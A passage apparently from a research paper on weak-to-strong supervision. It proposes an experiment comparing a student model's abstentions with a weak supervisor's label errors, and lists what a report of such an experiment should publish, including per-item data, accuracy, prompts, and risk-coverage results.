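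Existing designs would be fairly easy to combine. An experimenter could train a student on weak labels, ask it the same questions with and without an abstention option, as Kumaran and colleagues did, and compare its abstentions with the supervisor's saved labels.

### What a report should contain

A file with one row per test item is the most valuable thing to publish. It should contain the reference answer, the supervisor's label and probability, and the student's response, confidence and forced answer. The written report should also include:

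- the accuracy of the supervisor, student and ceiling model, with confidence intervals, and the results of the label audit
- every use of true labels, including to train a classifier, set a threshold or choose between versions of the student
- the full prompt and the rule for recognising an abstention
- who decides the declined items, and the assumed cost of an abstention
- the eight counts of answered and declined items
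- risk and supervisor-error recall at each coverage, with risk shown separately inside and outside the supervisor-error region
- target and realised risk on harder items
- the result of each control in this section, including any that the student failed
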